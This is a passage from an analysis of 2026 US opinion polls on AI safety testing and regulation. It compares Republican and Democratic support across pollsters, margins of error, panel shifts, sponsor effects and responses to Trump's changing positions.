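The arguments in favor did better, convincing between 77% and 86%. In the end 84% of Republicans favored the test, so at least 57% (84 + 73 − 100) found the objection about bureaucrats convincing and still favored the test. Republicans seem to have held the objection less firmly, since only 28% found it very convincing, while 48% found the argument that untested programs had already done serious harm very convincing.

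This survey covered the objections more thoroughly than any other discussed here, which makes it hard to dismiss Republican support as a reflex. The 84% still overstates that support a little. Respondents had to favor or oppose the test, with no "not sure" option. When they rated it from 0 to 10, only 76% of Republicans put it above the midpoint, which the program had labeled "just tolerable". The question also allowed an independent body to run the tests, which may have appealed to people wary of officials.

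The Program for Public Consultation's earlier "in-depth" surveys gave respondents briefings and arguments, but its 2026 surveys dropped most of this. The state and district questionnaire, in *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), turns to AI after 36 questions on other topics. It gives a short introduction and then asks people to favor or oppose each proposal. The program distinguishes both its national and local surveys of 2026 from the in-depth ones, so respondents to the February national survey probably had no briefing either.

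That makes the fall from 84% to 78% hard to interpret. Republican support may have slipped slightly, or the briefing may have raised support in 2025. The drop could also come from how the questions were chosen. The program picked its 2026 questions because they had done well with both parties before, and results selected for being high tend to be somewhat lower the next time. Still, more than three-quarters of Republicans favored the test without a briefing, so the briefing can't have created the majority.

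### Thirty-nine states and districts

In surveys of 19,564 adults, Republican support for the test ranged from 69% to 91% across competitive states and districts. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports similar ranges for government audits (59% to 80%) and a federal agency (66% to 85%).

A 22-point range looks like real regional disagreement, but chance could produce most of it. A district sample of 400 to 600 adults might include about 170 Republicans. If true support were 78% everywhere, the standard error of each result would be

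√( 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 170 ) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

The highest and lowest of 39 such results would typically differ by about 4.3 standard errors, or 14 points. Weighting could widen that gap to about 18 points, while the larger state samples would narrow it slightly. The 69% result in one district therefore doesn't show that Republicans there are unusually doubtful.

The local surveys do show that the national majority doesn't come from a few places, but they leave out safe Republican seats. In 2025 the program found that support for the test was modestly lower among all respondents in the most Republican states (74%) than in the most Democratic ones (85%).

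### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. 1,241 people took part in both surveys.

The table shows how Republicans in this probability-based panel rated the government's efforts to regulate AI.

| Republicans, including leaners | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
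| Too little | 53% | 58% |
| About the right amount | 38% | 31% |
| Too much | 7% | 9% |
| Not sure | 1% | 3% |

It is tempting to read the first row as a response to Claude Mythos and the arguments that followed. But there were only 510 Republicans in the first survey and 515 in the second. After Annenberg's design effect of 1.67, the margins of error are 5.6 and 5.5 points, and the margin for the change is

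√( 5.6² + 5.5² ) = 7.9 points.

The five-point rise is well within the margin of error. That margin is slightly too cautious, because the calculation treats the two samples as independent when most of the respondents are the same people. Annenberg calculated the change both ways for the full sample, and tracking individuals reduced the margin by about a fifth. The same reduction would bring the Republican margin to around six points, still larger than the rise. The seven-point fall in "about the right amount" is close to the margin.

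Over the same four months, the share of Republicans on the panel who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 39% to 54%, so the panel would have picked up a shift of similar size in their views on regulation.

A total can stay steady even when many people change their answers. The same five-point rise would result if 15% of Republicans switched to "too little" and 10% switched away from it. Annenberg measured this for some questions by correlating each person's two answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The figure was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for data centers, so people's views were fairly consistent but far from fixed. Annenberg published no such figure for regulation.

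Other pollsters have asked new samples of the whole public the same questions again. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% of likely voters in September said the government needs to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, a change within the margin of error. Navigator Research found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025.

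The priority people gave AI changed much faster. In Navigator's surveys, the share naming it among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. None of these trends includes Republican figures for both the start and the end. The trends suggest that people who already wanted regulation came to care more about it, not that more people came to want it.

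### What different pollsters found

Navigator found in October that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, which ended on October 5, found that the same share of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, according to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

In a third survey from that fortnight, AP-NORC (2026) asked about the speed of AI development. It interviewed 669 Republicans and Republican leaners on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. About half of them thought AI was developing too fast, as did about three-quarters of Democrats (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

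The low outlier is a June 1–4 poll of 2,585 registered voters that Noble Predictive Insights conducted for the news outlet The Center Square (2026). Of the 915 Republicans surveyed, 37% said there was too little government regulation of AI.

The table sets these beside the main results from earlier sections. All the surveys are from 2026.

| Poll | What respondents said | Republicans | Democrats | Sample | Sponsor |
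|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, May | Favor the White House's safety vetting | 90% (Trump voters) | 79% (Harris voters) | Voters, recruitment not stated | Policy group |
| University of Maryland, February | Require a government test of decision-making AI | 78% | 82% | Adults, opt-in | University |
| Fox News, May | Put protecting the public before innovation | 77% | 83% | Registered voters, from voter file | News outlet |
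| ARI, May | Support federal testing plan, with Trump named | 76% | Not surveyed | Republican voters, recruitment not stated | Advocacy group |
| AIPI, June | Support formal safety review | 66% | 64% | Likely voters, opt-in | Advocacy group |
| Navigator, October | Want more regulation | 61% | 74% | Americans, recruitment not stated | Project led by Democratic pollsters |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September–October | Support stricter regulation | 61% | 80% | Registered voters, recruitment not stated | News agency |
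| Annenberg, June–July | Government has done too little | 58% | 80% | Adults, probability-based | University |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters | Adults, probability-based | News agency and research center |
| The Center Square, June | Too little regulation | 37% | 53% | Registered voters, recruitment not stated | News outlet |
| Rasmussen, September | Government needs to regulate AI | 64% of all voters | 64% of all voters | Likely voters, phone and online | Pollster itself |

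Republicans are much more favorable when pollsters describe a particular safeguard, or ask them to choose between safety and innovation, than when pollsters ask whether there should be more regulation than now. Democratic support is 13 to 22 points higher than Republican support on the four general regulation questions with figures for both parties, but the parties are within a few points of each other on Maryland's question about testing and AIPI's question about formal review.

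One explanation is that answering "more regulation" or "too little" implies criticism of the current government. A Republican who thinks Trump is doing fine may be reluctant to give those answers but still agree that somebody should test a dangerous product. The word "regulation" probably puts some Republicans off too. Either way, it is safer to say that the parties agree on specific AI safeguards than on the general direction of AI policy.

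### The 37% outlier

The Center Square and Annenberg asked nearly the same question within weeks of each other, but their results among Republicans differ by 21 points, more than chance can explain.

Undecided respondents account for part of the difference between the two polls. In The Center Square's poll, 18% of all voters were not sure, compared with 1% in Annenberg's. Among the whole public, 45% answered "too little" in The Center Square's poll and 68% in Annenberg's, a gap of 23 points. Excluding those who were not sure narrows it to about 14. The rest presumably comes from how the firms found their respondents, and perhaps from Annenberg counting leaners as Republicans.

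A low share of voters saying there is "too little" regulation also doesn't mean that voters oppose regulation. Only 13% of all voters in The Center Square's poll said there was too much. Mike Noble, who founded the polling firm, said that many people "haven't made up their minds". That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about polls that give people no easy way to say they are undecided.

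The pollsters disagree even more about age. The Center Square found that 37% of people under 30 and 55% of those over 65 say there is too little regulation, which fits AIPI's finding that younger voters are less supportive of review. But in Annenberg's June–July survey the figures were 74% and 70%. Maryland's 2025 survey found 84% support for the test among people under 35 and 80% among those 65 and over, and AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried than older people about the speed of AI. Republican support therefore seems to depend less on older voters than AIPI's survey alone suggests.

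News coverage can make agreement between pollsters look greater than it is. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) and the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* both report AIPI's June survey, so they add no new evidence. The Miami Herald also says 64% of Republicans would support a formal review process. That figure matches AIPI's forced-choice question on drug-style review, while the 66% in the table comes from a different question. A reader could easily mistake the two numbers for results from separate polls.

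### Does the sponsor change the result?

When organizations without a stake ask about a concrete safeguard or about protecting the public, they find Republican majorities about as large as ARI's. The advocacy groups' numbers are mostly in the upper half of the table, which looks suspicious, but the University of Maryland's and Fox News's numbers are there too, and neither organization was campaigning for AI testing.

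Rasmussen and Navigator found similar support among the whole public, with 64% for regulating AI in Rasmussen's poll and 66% for more regulation in Navigator's. Rasmussen is popular with conservatives and funds its own polls through subscriptions and advertising, while two Democratic firms lead Navigator. Rasmussen's respondents could also choose the opposing view that government should stay out of the way and let the free market decide, and 26% did.

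Sponsors seem to affect results more through their choice of questions. The specific safeguards that ARI and AIPI asked about poll well. A group that opposed those safeguards could honestly report much lower Republican support by asking whether the federal government should regulate more than it does now, or by mentioning the risk of losing the lead to China, as Napolitan News Service did.

None of the sponsors in the table is an AI company or a political group financed by one, so the comparison is one-sided. A survey for a network such as Leading the Future would balance ARI's. If it used neutral wording and still found that most Republicans support required testing, that would be stronger evidence than another poll from a group that favors testing.

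### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Trump changed position several times, which offers a rough test of whether Republican voters followed him. They had room to do so because views on AI had not yet become firmly partisan. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a February–March survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 22% of Republicans thought she would have done about the same, compared with 6% on immigration.

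| Period | Trump's position | Republican opinion |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | His AI Action Plan opposes regulation | 84% favor a government test of decision-making AI |
| February–March 2026 | Still committed to deregulation | 78% favor that test; 53% say government has done too little |
| May 2026 | Considers testing before release | 76% support the plan |
| June–July 2026 | Has signed a voluntary order | 66% support formal review; 58% say government has done too little |
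| September–October 2026 | Says AI's only needed guardrail is a strong president; signs a voluntary accord | 61% want more regulation |

Maryland's highest figure for support came just after the White House had published a plan opposing regulation. If Republicans simply took their view from Trump, support should have been low in 2025, high in May and lower again afterward. But few respondents may have known about the plan, in which case it could not have influenced most of their answers.

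Annenberg's panel is a better test because both surveys asked the same questions of mostly the same people. The share of Republicans who thought the government was doing enough fell from 38% to 31%, even though Trump had signed his June order by the second survey, which might have persuaded loyal Republicans that it was. The margin of error is too large to show that Republicans moved away from him, but a fall of more than about three points in the share answering "too little" is unlikely.

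By October, when Trump had come out more openly against legal requirements, 61% of Republican voters still wanted stricter AI regulation, according to 商傳媒. A third thought his administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, so at least 28% wanted stricter regulation without making that criticism.

This is decent evidence against a large swing in response to Trump, but it has two big gaps. Annenberg's surveys were done before and after May, so enthusiasm for his testing plan could have surged and faded between them. The arrival of Mythos and the hack of Hugging Face could also have pushed Republicans toward regulation while Trump pushed them away from it, leaving the totals almost unchanged.

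ARI's May poll and AIPI's June poll asked about testing too differently for their results to show whether Republican opinion changed. ARI could find out by repeating its May survey word for word. With 750 Republicans and a 4-point margin of error each time, it could detect a change of about six points. But an exact repeat would be awkward now because the question credits Trump with a plan he has since abandoned.
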